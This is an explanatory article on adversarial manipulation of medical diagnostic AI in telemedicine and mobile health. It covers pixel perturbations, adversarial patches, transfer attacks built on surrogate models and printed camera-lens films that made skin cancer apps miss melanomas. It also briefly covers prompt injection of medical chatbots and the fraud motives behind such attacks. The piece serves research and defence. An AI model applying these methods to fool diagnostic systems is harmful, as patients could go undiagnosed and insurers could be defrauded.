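# Adversarial Manipulation of Diagnostic AI in Telemedicine and Mobile Health

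## How a remote diagnosis is made and where it can be altered

Adversarial manipulation of diagnostic AI means deliberately altering what a medical model receives, runs or returns so that it gives a wrong answer. The model may be a classifier that sorts skin photographs into suspicious and benign, a program that looks for irregular rhythms in a smartwatch's heart tracing, or a general chatbot that answers a patient's typed question. In telemedicine (care at a distance) and mobile health (care through phones and wearable devices), the patient usually produces the input at home, often with no clinician present.

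Attacks of this kind began outside medicine. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates early known instances to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to 2004, when researchers showed that spam filters could be misled. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to mislead neural networks, and the first medical demonstrations followed in 2018. The central term in this research is "adversarial example", which means an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gives a wrong answer, usually with a change people overlook. The change is called the perturbation. A system's attack surface is every point at which an outsider, a user or an insider can influence what the system receives, runs or returns. It is much wider than adversarial examples, and a good part of it can be attacked without mathematics.

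### One photograph, six stages

Suppose a woman notices that a mole on her forearm has darkened. She opens an app, photographs the mole, and a minute later reads whether she should see a dermatologist.

When taking the photo, the patient chooses the mole, the light, the distance and the camera. She could photograph somebody else's mole or a picture on a screen. Anyone else who handles the phone can also interfere, for instance by putting a sticker on the camera. In a hospital, a radiographer checks the patient's identity, positions her and operates a machine that the hospital maintains, whereas at home nobody supervises the patient and no institution manages the device.

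Some people try to deceive software that checks their images remotely when money depends on the result. NIST reports that the face recognition service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool identity checks for US state workforce agencies in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or showed images of others to claim pandemic unemployment benefits. Federal prosecutors later described a New Jersey man who used wigs to get fake driver's licences past the same service in a $2.5 million fraud. A patient sending a mole photograph to diagnostic software is similarly alone with a camera, though the image rarely brings a payout like that.

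The phone's software then sharpens and compresses the picture, and the app, or sometimes the server, reduces it to the size the model accepts. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) prepared images for a melanoma classifier by cropping each to a central square, shrinking it and cropping again to 224 × 224 pixels. This leaves 50,176 pixels, while a phone camera may record twelve million. The phone's owner can swap the file before upload, and so can a tampered copy of the app or any malicious program with enough permissions. Lighting, angle, compression and shrinking can all weaken the effect of a mark made on the skin, but a perturbation added after the shrinking reaches the model intact.

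The photograph then travels over a home network and the internet to the app company's storage, and perhaps a copy goes into a clinic's records. Encryption keeps out most eavesdroppers along the way, so the people best placed to alter the file are those who can reach it at either end: employees, contractors, or a thief with a stolen password. A hospital has less of an advantage here than the phrase "closed network" suggests. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, cite an investigation that found more than 45 million medical images on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries, which anyone could open without hacking tools. They add that DICOM, the standard hospitals use to exchange images, predates concern about cybersecurity and has serious security gaps. Strangers could view the images on these servers,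 but changing one also requires permission to write to the server, and the count does not show how many servers allowed that.

The company's engineers, its suppliers and anyone who contributes training data can alter the model. Data poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from so that it later makes errors the attacker has chosen. (*On the assessment of robustness of telemedicine applications*, a study of a mammogram classifier, instead uses "poisoned" for altered images meant to mislead the model.) If the app uses an on-device model, which the phone stores and runs without the provider's server, the phone's owner can copy the model and study it for as long as they like.

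The model outputs a number, and a threshold turns it into a diagnosis. Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat (2021), in *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, point out that the choice of threshold often depends more on business or clinical concerns than on technology. An insider who moves the threshold can change the diagnoses of thousands of patients without altering their photographs. A patient can also edit a screenshot of the result before forwarding it.

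In the last step, a person or system acts on the model's answer. This may be the patient alone, a doctor who reads a referral, an insurer's claims software, or, in Utah's pilots, an AI system that issues or renews prescriptions. A remote doctor may have only one photograph and the model's assessment of it, whereas a hospital doctor has the patient in the building and often has earlier images and colleagues to consult. If the app returns "benign" and the patient doesn't seek further care, nobody else reviews the case.

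### Why a small change can alter the answer

The simplest diagnostic model is a weighted sum. Take the photograph in shades of grey, as 50,176 brightness values *x* between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The model has one weight *w* for each pixel, multiplies each brightness by its weight and adds up the products:

score = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Above a threshold, the app reports a suspicious mole. Now let someone change every pixel, but by no more than a small amount ε. Where a weight is positive, brightening that pixel raises the score; where it is negative, darkening does. If every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign, every product pushes the same way, and the score rises by

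ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

No other change within the limit can raise it further, and the opposite change lowers it by the same amount. With every |w| equal to 0.001 and ε equal to 0.01, the shift is 0.01 × 50,176 × 0.001, or about 0.50. Each pixel changes by one percent of the range from black to white, or about 2.5 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.01, the effects mostly cancel. Their sum averages zero, and its typical size grows only with the square root of the number of pixels, which gives 0.01 × 0.001 × 224, or about 0.002. The aligned change has 224 times the effect, though it moves no single pixel further.

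If the threshold is zero, a mole that scores 0.3 counts as suspicious. Noise leaves the score at about 0.3. The aligned change, with its signs reversed, lowers the score by 0.5 to −0.2, and the app reports a benign mole. A mole that scored 2 would still be reported as suspicious, so on these figures the attack changes the result only for moles that score close to the threshold. A colour image has three values per pixel, which gives the model 150,528 inputs, and if the weights stay the same size, the shift triples to about 1.5.

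The argument comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They trained a model of this kind to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the aligned change raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They allowed each pixel to move by a quarter of the range, far more than in the mole example, reasoning that people can still read such digits easily.

Modern diagnostic models are deep networks, which stack many layers of such sums and apply a nonlinear function after each, so no pixel has a fixed weight. Each pixel does have a slope, which is how much the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that engineers build these networks to behave almost linearly, because linear parts are easier to train, so the slopes could stand in for the weights. A single step along the slopes made a multi-layer network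 misread 89.4% of the altered digits.

Taken strictly, the claim is false. A common type of deep network is made up of many linear pieces, and the strict claim implies that a picture and its adversarial version lie on the same one. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, computed exactly which pieces lie between the two and found that the path crossed many, typically more than a random path did. The slopes along the path differed from the starting slope by over 250% on average.

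A weaker version of the linear explanation has held up better. In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) argue that a network is exactly linear very close to a picture, "almost linear" at the distance where adversarial examples typically lie, and not linear far away. They proved this for a simple two-layer network under restrictive assumptions about the data. They also built an attack that uses linear reasoning to choose which wrong answer to aim for. It matched every success of the standard test suite, AutoAttack, on the robust models they tried, and ran about five times faster on a large image collection. The two findings can largely be reconciled, because the slope at the starting point can describe the whole path poorly and still point roughly the right way. An attacker who finds the slope unreliable can take many small steps and recompute it at each.

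Small changes add up in deep networks too, so thousands of tiny changes, each in the right direction, produce a large one. Bortsova and colleagues in effect tested the worked example on medical images. They measured the AUC, the chance that a model scores a diseased image higher than a healthy one, where 0.5 is guessing. For models that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, a perturbation of at most one percent of the brightness range cut the AUC from 0.86 to 0.44. Nearly all of that drop came from the arrangement of the pixel changes rather than their size, since shuffling the same changes into random positions brought the AUC back to 0.85. Lymph node slides showed the same pattern, with an AUC of 0.87 on clean images, 0.56 on perturbed ones and 0.87 after shuffling.

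Researchers have not settled why training leaves networks with such weak directions. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of all images that a network confidently places in one class. For a standard network with 150,528 inputs, that set spreads over more than 130,000 dimensions, while real photographs of the class vary in about 20. A set that large passes close to almost any image, including images of other things. Across 18 networks, those whose sets had fewer dimensions resisted attack better, but even the most robust networks had sets with far more dimensions than real photographs vary in.

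### What the attacker has to know

Computing the slopes requires access to the model's internal parameters. Attacks that use this access are called white-box, and those that don't are called black-box. Having a model on a device brings the device's owner much closer to white-box access, whereas outsiders see only the answers from a model on a company's server. NIST describes black-box methods that repeatedly submit slightly different inputs and use the answers to infer which direction to change the input, some with fewer than 1,000 queries. Hospital staff would probably notice a stranger submitting a thousand scans, but the user of a skin app can just keep taking pictures unless the company limits or monitors submissions.

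The other black-box route needs no queries. The attacker trains a surrogate for the target model, makes adversarial examples against the surrogate, and sends them to the target. This works because inputs that fool one model tend to fool others, a property called transferability. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) offers an explanation. A network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap, and changing one disturbs others. Models that learn from similar data develop similar overlaps. In small artificial networks, the share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 98% as the overlaps became more alike.

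In medicine, target and surrogate models are often alike because they share components. Many developers start with a network already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of everyday photographs, then train it further on medical images. When the target and surrogate both started that way and shared a design, Bortsova and colleagues found that attacks built on the surrogate cut the target's AUC on retinal photographs from 0.94 to 0.00, meaning the target ranked practically every diseased eye below every healthy one. When both were trained from scratch, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.44. When only the target had been pretrained on ImageNet, its AUC fell much less, to 0.80. On lymph node slides, however, shared pretraining made attacks weaker. Attacks were also weaker when the surrogate was trained on different patients, even patients from the same collection. The team advised developers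 against relying only on standard networks and public data, and against publishing design details.

Chatbots can be manipulated through text, without gradients or a surrogate model. A vision–language model takes images and text together and answers in text. Prompt injection, a term dating from 2022, is text placed in a model's input that the model treats as an instruction or as established fact. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the weakness to the way language models work. The developer's instructions, the patient's message and any attached letter reach the model as one run of text, and the model predicts what comes next. Current language models do not separate commands from data as database software can. David C thinks the problem may never go away completely, and he advises limiting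 what the system can do once someone has misled it. The injected text may come from the patient, or from someone with no access to the system who wrote a document that it later reads, which security specialists call indirect prompt injection. In a diagnostic setting, the text need not look like a command, and a false statement about an earlier test result may be enough.

### Reading an attack success rate

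The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the model gets wrong. It includes inputs the model would have got wrong anyway, so it is hard to interpret without the model's original error rate. For example, a model might misjudge 20 of 100 mole photographs before anyone tampers with them. If an attack makes it misjudge 40 of the other 80 and leaves the first 20 wrong, the attack success rate is 60%, but the attack raised the error rate by only 40 percentage points.

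Publications count successful attacks differently. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of radar image recognition, counts only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, which would give 50% here. Xu and colleagues report a "fooling ratio", the share of all images whose label changes, including wrong answers that become right. For chatbots, the success rate can be high even before any attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) discusses a test with 160 supposedly harmful requests in which the "success" rate was between 31% and 52% with no attack applied, partly because some of the requests were not really harmful.

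A single rate also combines two errors with very different consequences. A patient whose melanoma an app calls benign may die, while one whose harmless mole it calls suspicious has a worrying week and an appointment. Kulkarni and colleagues give an example with 100 scans, ten of them abnormal, in which a model is right 85% of the time but misses half of the abnormal ones. A single rate can hide the same problem in an attack, so it is more useful to count how many diseased cases the model labels healthy, and how many healthy cases it labels diseased, before and after the attack.

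Low attack success rates call for equal suspicion. As Salvatore and colleagues note, nobody can try every possible perturbation, so a model's measured resistance is only an upper limit on its true resistance. The most common defence is adversarial training, in which a model is trained on adversarial examples so that it resists them. In experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, it cut one network's error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Such a gain lasts only if it withstands adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. According to NIST, researchers have repeatedly published defences after testing them against weak attackers, and others have then broken those defences with stronger methods.

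### Four questions for every case

In security research, a threat model is a description of who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can access. For remote diagnosis, most of this description comes from asking who can access the input, what they gain by changing it, what the output triggers, and who would notice an attack.

The patient always has access to the input, as does anyone she lends her phone to. Strangers mostly do not, unless they get into the app, the storage or the model. The most likely attacker is therefore often the patient rather than an outsider, contrary to the usual picture of an attack.

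That makes it hard to assume that an attacker would gain anything, and an attack that works perfectly in the laboratory is a small threat if nobody with access gains from it. A woman worried about a mole has no reason to trick her own app into calling it benign. She might have one if the result went to a life insurer, and she might want the mole to look suspicious if that brought a quicker appointment, a sick note or a drug. Other people have their own motives, and Bortsova and colleagues mention false referrals, unnecessary prescriptions and clinical trials biased towards a company's product.

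The harm from a manipulated output depends on what the output triggers. Advice to see a doctor leads to a second assessment, but a payment, a prescription or a decision to do nothing may not.

NIST describes a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages that sent images it was unsure of to human analysts. Among 4,600 of these images, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, which the attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without computing gradients. Many health apps have no one to review doubtful cases, and an error may come to light only months later, when the patient becomes ill. By then, a doctor would probably attribute it to an ordinary mistake by the model, and the original mole would no longer be there to photograph again.

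## The 2018 and 2019 papers on medical images and billing fraud

On 11 April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it had approved the first image-reading software that could make a diagnosis without a clinician, a program for diabetic eye disease. Four days later, a team at Harvard and MIT released the first version of a paper on how to make such software fail, *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2019). Finlayson, Chung and colleagues attacked three models, one each for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and skin cancer.

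### The experiments

The team modelled its three classifiers on well-known systems from 2016 and 2017. One was for photographs of the retina, one for chest X-rays, and one for dermoscopic images, which are photographs of the skin taken through a magnifying instrument. For each, the team took ResNet-50, a standard network already trained on ImageNet, and trained it on public images for the medical task. On unaltered images, the classifiers did about as well as the systems they were modelled on, with AUCs of 0.91 for the retina, 0.94 for the chest and 0.86 for the skin.

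One attack changed every pixel slightly, following the model's gradient in many small steps. The other covered part of the image with a conspicuous patch. The team optimised the patch over the whole training set, at many positions and angles, so that a single patch would work on any image. As a control, they pasted in ordinary patches taken from the real images that the model classified most confidently. They ran each attack white-box and then black-box. For the black-box version, they built the attack on a separately trained model of the same design.

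| Share of images classified correctly | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Slight change to every pixel, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Slight change to every pixel, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Ordinary patch | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

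The ordinary patches did far less damage than the adversarial ones, so covering part of the image does not explain the result. Accuracy understates the ordinary patches' effect, though. On chest X-rays, they lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points but cut the AUC from 0.94 to 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. A model that called nearly every X-ray healthy would get similar scores if about nine in ten were healthy.

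Some features of the design favoured the attacker. The team pushed every image towards the wrong diagnosis, from diseased to healthy or the reverse, which requires knowing the right answer and drives the AUC to zero. A clinic seeking payment for more operations would push images in one direction only. The surrogate model also closely resembled the target, with the same design, the same pretraining and, according to Bortsova and colleagues, the same training data. The team called the pixel changes imperceptible but reported no test in which clinicians looked for them. Bortsova and colleagues also judged visibility by looking at the images themselves, and they recommended a blinded study with medical experts.

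Later work has repeatedly confirmed the basic finding. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, an April 2026 review, cites experiments in which tiny perturbations cut accuracy to 25.6% on CT scans, 23.9% on mammograms and 6.4% on MRI. It adds that adversarial training rarely restores the original performance. According to *LatAtk*, a 2025 paper on attacks aimed at lesions, Ma and colleagues found that medical images need smaller changes than everyday photographs to fool a model, but that software can detect the altered images more easily because the changes spread well beyond the diseased area. Bortsova and colleagues disputed how broadly the conclusion that medical images are easier to attack applies. That conclusion came from white-box tests, and in their own black-box tests the changes became visible before the attack reached full strength.

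Finlayson and colleagues also thought medicine was especially vulnerable because hospitals take images with standard positioning and exposure, so an attack does not have to work under varied lighting and angles. That argument is weaker when a patient photographs a mole at home, though it still holds if she alters the file afterwards.

### Why the attacker might be a doctor

In March 2019, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues brought the subject to a wider audience with *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, a policy article in *Science*. Most of it discusses why someone would attack medical AI, starting with American health insurance. Insurers process billions of claims a year. Doctors and hospitals earn more when an insurer accepts an expensive claim, while the insurer saves money by refusing it. Insurers had already invested heavily in machine learning to process billing codes,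 the standard codes for diagnoses and treatments, so anyone who could manipulate that software could influence payments.

Manipulation is also hard to detect in medicine because the correct diagnosis is often disputed. For many moles, no individual doctor can say definitively from a photograph whether the mole is cancerous. Someone who altered only borderline photographs could nudge each decision in the same direction, and a human reviewer would see nothing odd in any of them.

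The article then describes how some doctors and hospitals already use "upcoding", which means billing for a more expensive service than the one they performed, or exaggerate the time a patient spent under anaesthesia. Other practices are harder to condemn. The Endocrine Society, a professional body, advised on its website against billing for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to reject the combination. It recommended billing instead for the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. Every code on such a claim is accurate, but the doctor leaves out another accurate code to avoid a likely rejection.

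Finlayson and colleagues expected an arms race with insurers to lead from these habits to adversarial examples. Suppose an insurer pays for removing a mole only if a melanoma classifier has confirmed the need. A dishonest dermatologist could submit an image of another patient's melanoma. The insurer could then check the patient's identity, because skin photographs, X-rays and retinal images are often as individual as fingerprints. The dermatologist could defeat that check by perturbing the patient's own image, which would change the diagnosis but leave the patient recognisable. The 2018 paper gives a real example of a dishonest dermatologist, a Florida doctor who received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures.

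Such an attacker needs no break-in. The dermatologist legitimately handles the patient, the camera and the file, and if an insurer took photographs straight from patients' phones, the claimant would be in the same position. The two papers suggest other insiders as well. An insurer might alter mildly abnormal retinal images to avoid paying for eye surgery, or a drug company might alter the scans taken after treatment in a trial. A doctor convinced that a patient needed an opioid might type phrases chosen to get the prescription past an insurer's risk model. (Patients' own motives to obtain drugs matter more where software does the prescribing, as in Utah's pilots.)

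The argument is weakest in assuming that a classifier decides payment. Both papers presented such a classifier as something insurers or regulators might introduce, though the *Science* article reported that many insurers were beginning to ask for images and text as proof. Upcoding shows that people will exploit a rule when it pays, but not that they would bother to compute a perturbation when a different billing code gets them the same money.

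As a remedy, the authors considered keeping vulnerable algorithms out of clinics until they could be made resistant, but concluded that this might do more harm than good because adequate resistance was not close. They also discussed the "procrastination principle" from the early design of the internet, which holds that engineers should often leave a problem unsolved until it arises. They left open whether medicine should follow it, since acting early might prevent the problem or might commit regulators to the wrong threat model.

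They proposed that the recording device compute and store a hash of each file at the moment of capture. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Investigators could later compare the stored hash with a hash of the file the model received. They suggested that regulators extend the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments, the federal rules for medical laboratories, to cover such practices. The 2018 paper also proposed sending raw images to a third party for analysis, so that neither the doctor nor the insurer could interfere.

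A hash can detect only changes made after an image is captured. Finlayson and colleagues had already noted that a patch placed in front of the lens would go undetected, and in *Science* they gave a subtler example. Rotating an image can change a model's output, and a dermatologist may hold the camera at any angle. The problem is harder at home, where the attacker may own the device that computes the hash.

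### Attack or workaround

Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, replied that the article had described only half of the behaviour. He defined a workaround as an input that someone crafts to make a model correct a mistake, the opposite of an adversarial attack. The two are easy to tell apart in a laboratory, where the researcher knows the right label, but in a clinic often nobody knows it, and then a doctor who adjusts an input to get a patient's treatment approved may be doing either. The usual definition of an adversarial example depends on intent and on there being a mistake, but Slee argued that machine learning can't determine the intent and often can't establish the mistake.

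His main example came from Ontario, where the legal scholar Jennifer Raso studied welfare caseworkers after the province gave them an automated system for deciding entitlements. The caseworkers learned to enter clients' details in ways that produced decisions closer to their own reading of the clients' needs and the law. He also cited a survey, then almost 20 years old, on American doctors who manipulated reimbursement rules for their patients' benefit. The survey paper mentioned a suspicion that some insurers routinely refused covered services and approved them on appeal, knowing that many patients and doctors would not have time to appeal.

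Slee therefore objected to the proposed remedies, arguing that hashes would block workarounds along with fraud and reduce doctors' work to data entry, and that using them would mean accepting the insurer's view of who the attacker is. Postponing the problem would hide the cost of supervising these systems, making machine diagnosis look cheaper than it is.

His second point was a little unfair, because he treated procrastination as the authors' recommendation when they had posed it as a question. He also said that the *Science* article largely neglected manipulation by insurers. It did, but the 2018 paper had described an insurer altering retinal images. The opioid example in *Science* is itself a workaround, though neither he nor the authors call it one.

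The hash objection applies to fewer cases than Slee suggested. The Ontario caseworkers chose what to type, as does a doctor who words a note carefully. A hash of the note would match, because nobody changed the note after writing it. A hash would stop changes to the pixels of a finished image, which are hard to defend as professional judgement. A doctor who thinks a classifier has misread a mole can say so openly in an appeal, whereas hidden noise also misleads any other model that later processes the image.

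Slee is more convincing about the word "attack". A log of altered or repeated inputs is not enough to tell who was cheating. A patient who photographs the same mole five times until the app tells her to see a doctor may be gaming the app or correcting a poor first picture. Finlayson and colleagues showed that the manipulation works on realistic models and that people with access have reasons to want it. Neither side measured how often doctors' manipulations correct errors and how often they create them, and a fair rule would need both figures.

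### How much the attacker must know

An insider at a clinic usually has the images but not the insurer's model, so the attack would depend on a surrogate model. The 2018 experiments used a surrogate nearly identical to the target, which favors the attacker. Bortsova and colleagues tested conditions less favorable to the attacker. They used two network designs and split each image collection by patient, so that a surrogate could be trained on different people than the target. The table gives the resulting AUCs.

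| Target and surrogate | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pretrained on ImageNet, no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Same design, same patients | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Different design, same patients | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Both trained from scratch, no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same design, same patients | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same design, other patients | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
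| Different design, other patients | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

Each mismatch between the attacker's model and the target weakens the attack, but no single one stops it. With pretrained retinal models, an attacker who assumed the wrong design still lowered the AUC to 0.24, far below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. With retinal models trained from scratch, a surrogate that had a different design and was trained on different patients, half as many as the target, lowered the AUC only from 0.86 to 0.80. Both sets of patients came from the same collection, so a company's private images, taken at other clinics with other cameras, would probably give more protection than these figures suggest.

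Pretraining raised the retinal model's AUC by 0.08 and the X-ray model's by 0.03, but did not raise the lymph node model's. The extra vulnerability was also largest for the retinal model and smallest for the lymph node model. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that where pretraining helps most, both networks keep more of what they learned from ImageNet and so make similar mistakes. Three kinds of image are a small basis for a general rule, but the explanation fits the overlapping concepts that Stevinson and colleagues described.

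A more recent study, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* by Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), seems to show that attacks transfer easily from one network to another. It covered 3,500 combinations of seven networks, seven attacks, four medical image collections and five sizes of perturbation. Black-box attacks succeeded 91% to 93% of the time between vision transformers, a newer type of network, and 72% to 82% of the time between convolutional networks, the older type that Finlayson and Bortsova used. The team did not test transfer between the two types.

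These rates are weak evidence about medical models. The team used networks pretrained on ImageNet without training them further on medical images. It counted every wrong answer after the attack as a success and did not report the error rate before the attack. A model guessing at random, with no attack, would be wrong 86% of the time on the collection with seven classes of skin lesion, 89% on the one with nine tissue classes, and 80% on the one with five retinal classes. The success rate also barely changed when the perturbation grew 16-fold, rising from 75.5% to 79.0% for convolutional networks. This may be because the models were mostly wrong already, which is a simpler explanation than Curl and colleagues' view that success has little to do with the size of the change. Their main recommendation, not to judge an attack by its success rate alone, is sound, and their own results illustrate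 it.

For a company that builds on public pretrained models, the most useful evidence comes from a smaller experiment by Bortsova and colleagues. They trained retinal models on about 3,900 photographs, roughly what a young company might have. The model trained from scratch reached an AUC of 0.61, and the pretrained one reached 0.88. They then attacked each using a surrogate model trained on ten times as many photographs of other patients. The pretrained model's AUC fell to 0.13, or to 0.45 if the surrogate had a different design. The model trained from scratch stayed at 0.60, but its AUC was already close to chance (0.5) before the attack. The same attacks did much less damage on X-rays and lymph node slides.

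Such a company can't sensibly give up pretraining. Doing so would guard against an attack that may never come, but a model with an AUC of 0.61 would fail patients every day. Bortsova and colleagues recommend unusual components and secrecy only as additions to other defences, and only where performance does not suffer much. They would also keep the methods and data for evaluating a model public, so that outsiders can check its safety. Secrecy about the rest also has a drawback, since Finlayson and colleagues expected peer review and approval to make most designs public anyway.

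Besides adding private images and saying little about its design, the company can test the product against surrogates an outsider could plausibly build. It should also limit repeated submissions, because the transfer figures are for an attacker who cannot query the target. Switching to a public model that someone else has adversarially trained may not help the field as a whole, because publishing such a model also gives attackers a better surrogate. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared 36 general image models and found that attacks built on adversarially trained models transferred significantly better than attacks built on ordinary ones.

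### Looking for a real case

In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care. A brief search, which did not systematically cover incident registers, found no documented case since then of anyone outside research using an adversarial example against a diagnostic model.

Apparent cases of real attacks on medical AI models tend to be conventional cyberattacks, experiments or hypothetical scenarios. *Poisoned pixels, phishing, prompt injection* (Behrends, 2026) reports on a session about such threats at a radiology congress in Vienna. The real attack the speakers described was the 2021 ransomware infection of Ireland's health service, which began with a phishing email, and their examples of manipulated models came from research. An AI Incident Database entry about manipulated medical chatbots reproduces Korea JoongAng Daily's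 *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026), a news report on an experiment. In an interview published by Karolinska Institutet (2026), a researcher who co-wrote a paper on poisoned medical data called its scenario of staged patient visits "hypothetical threat modelling, not a documented incident".

One page, AI Security Wire's *Incident Report* (2026), claims that someone altered between 340 and 400 chest X-rays at an NHS trust in the East of England over six weeks. The page is unsigned and names neither the trust nor the software company, and two searches found no confirmation elsewhere, so it is not evidence that the attack took place.

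The lack of cases is weak reassurance, since few people would recognise such an attack. Fraudsters may also not have needed one. *AI is making health insurance fraud faster, cheaper and harder to detect* (Recamara, 2026) describes health insurers strengthening their defences against "synthetic" fraud, which suggests fabricated material more than altered inputs to diagnostic models.

A Wisconsin dentist used images for insurance fraud without AI. According to Kenosha News' *Grafton dentist convicted of breaking patients' teeth in insurance fraud scheme*, he persuaded patients that they needed crowns, broke their teeth with a drill, photographed the damage and sent the pictures to insurers. DrBicuspid's *Dentist accused of breaking teeth in $4M fraud scheme* puts his billing for crowns at more than $4.2 million between 2016 and 2019. Busch reported in *Dentist convicted of breaking teeth sentenced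 to prison* that a court sentenced him to 54 months in prison and ordered him to pay just over $1 million. Finlayson and colleagues had predicted this kind of attacker, a provider who used images to get claims paid. But because he damaged the teeth and didn't alter the pictures, a hash taken at capture would have matched, and a model that reported broken teeth would have been right.

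## Three skin cancer apps and a sticker on the camera

A hash computed at capture would still match if someone had altered the light before it reached the camera's sensor. *Mobile applications for skin cancer detection are vulnerable* (Oda and Takemoto, May 2025) describes such an attack on three publicly available apps. Oda and Takemoto stuck a transparent film with a faint printed pattern over the camera lens and pointed the device at pictures of skin lesions. One of the apps missed 33 of 100 melanomas without the film and 83 with it.

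### One pattern for every photograph

Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, had introduced the method on everyday objects. They printed small dots on transparent film and stuck it to a camera lens. The dots are too close to the lens to be in focus, so each appears as a wide, pale blur that a viewer might take for dust. With white-box access to the model, the team computed a dot pattern to make it misclassify a computer keyboard as a mouse. In a 1,000-frame video shot from changing angles and distances, the model classified the keyboard correctly in 271 frames and as a mouse in 548.

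A film on the camera gives an attacker less control than editing the image file. Where a blurred dot of brightness c covers a pixel with strength α, the pixel's brightness changes from x to (1 − α)x + αc. If the model's score is a weighted sum of pixel brightnesses, it changes by the sum of wα(c − x) over all pixels, where w is each pixel's weight. Someone editing the file can choose whether to brighten or darken each pixel separately, but a blurred dot pulls thousands of neighbouring pixels towards the same colour, and the effects cancel where their weights have opposite signs. The attacker is therefore limited to features that extend over a large part of the picture, such as colour and shading.

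The film also stays the same from one photograph to the next, so the attacker has to find a single pattern, called a universal perturbation, that raises the average error over a large collection of images.

Oda and Takemoto had no access to the models inside the apps, so they relied on transferability. They trained eleven surrogate models on 7,000 images from ISIC 2018, a public collection of skin lesion pictures in seven diagnostic classes. Some surrogates were small enough to run on a phone, and others were larger. They classified 84% to 90% of 3,015 further images correctly. The team computed one pattern for each surrogate and tested it on the other ten by adding it to the image files. The pattern from ResNet-18, a small standard network, did best, with an average attack success rate of 83.5%.

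They then printed the patterns and tried them on three apps. They had found these in September 2024 by searching the Google and Apple stores for "skin cancer" and choosing ones that advertised neural networks. DermoApp runs entirely on the device and labels each lesion as melanoma or not melanoma. SkiniveMD is for health professionals and covers more than 50 skin conditions. Its developer states that it meets the European rules for Class I medical devices. Blemish Types sorts lesions into seven categories. Google Play listed more than 10,000 downloads each for DermoApp and SkiniveMD, and more than 1,000 for Blemish Types.

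### The melanomas the apps missed

The table shows the results for the ResNet-18 film.

| | DermoApp | SkiniveMD | Blemish Types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas tested | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Misread without the film | 33% | 60% | 15% |
| Misread with the film | 83% | 85% | 60% |
| Read correctly at first, misread with the film | 51 of 67 (76.1%) | 7 of 8 (87.5%) | 9 of 17 (52.9%) |
| Benign moles tested | 50 | 20 | 20 |
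| Misread without the film | 8% | 25% | 15% |
| Misread with the film | 6% | 25% | 10% |

SkiniveMD had already misread 12 of its 20 melanomas with nothing on the lens, so its 85%, the highest rate, overstates the attack's success. Counting only the melanomas that the app first read correctly is fairer.

For SkiniveMD, that leaves eight images, so each accounts for 12.5 percentage points. A standard 95% confidence interval for seven out of eight runs from about 53% to 98%. The interval is about 65% to 85% for DermoApp, which has 67 images, and 31% to 74% for Blemish Types. Eight images are therefore too few to show that SkiniveMD is more vulnerable than the other apps.

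The fairer measure can mislead when an app's answers are unstable, because it counts correct answers that turn wrong but not wrong answers that turn right. With another film, computed on a vision transformer called ViT-Base-16, on the lens, SkiniveMD misread four of the eight melanomas it had first read correctly, an apparent success rate of 50% for the film. Yet the app's error rate over all 20 melanomas stayed at 60%, so four others must have changed from wrong to right. An app that wavers between answers would give the same result with no film. The evidence of an effect is stronger for DermoApp, because the ResNet-18 film turned 51 of its correct answers wrong and only one wrong answer right.

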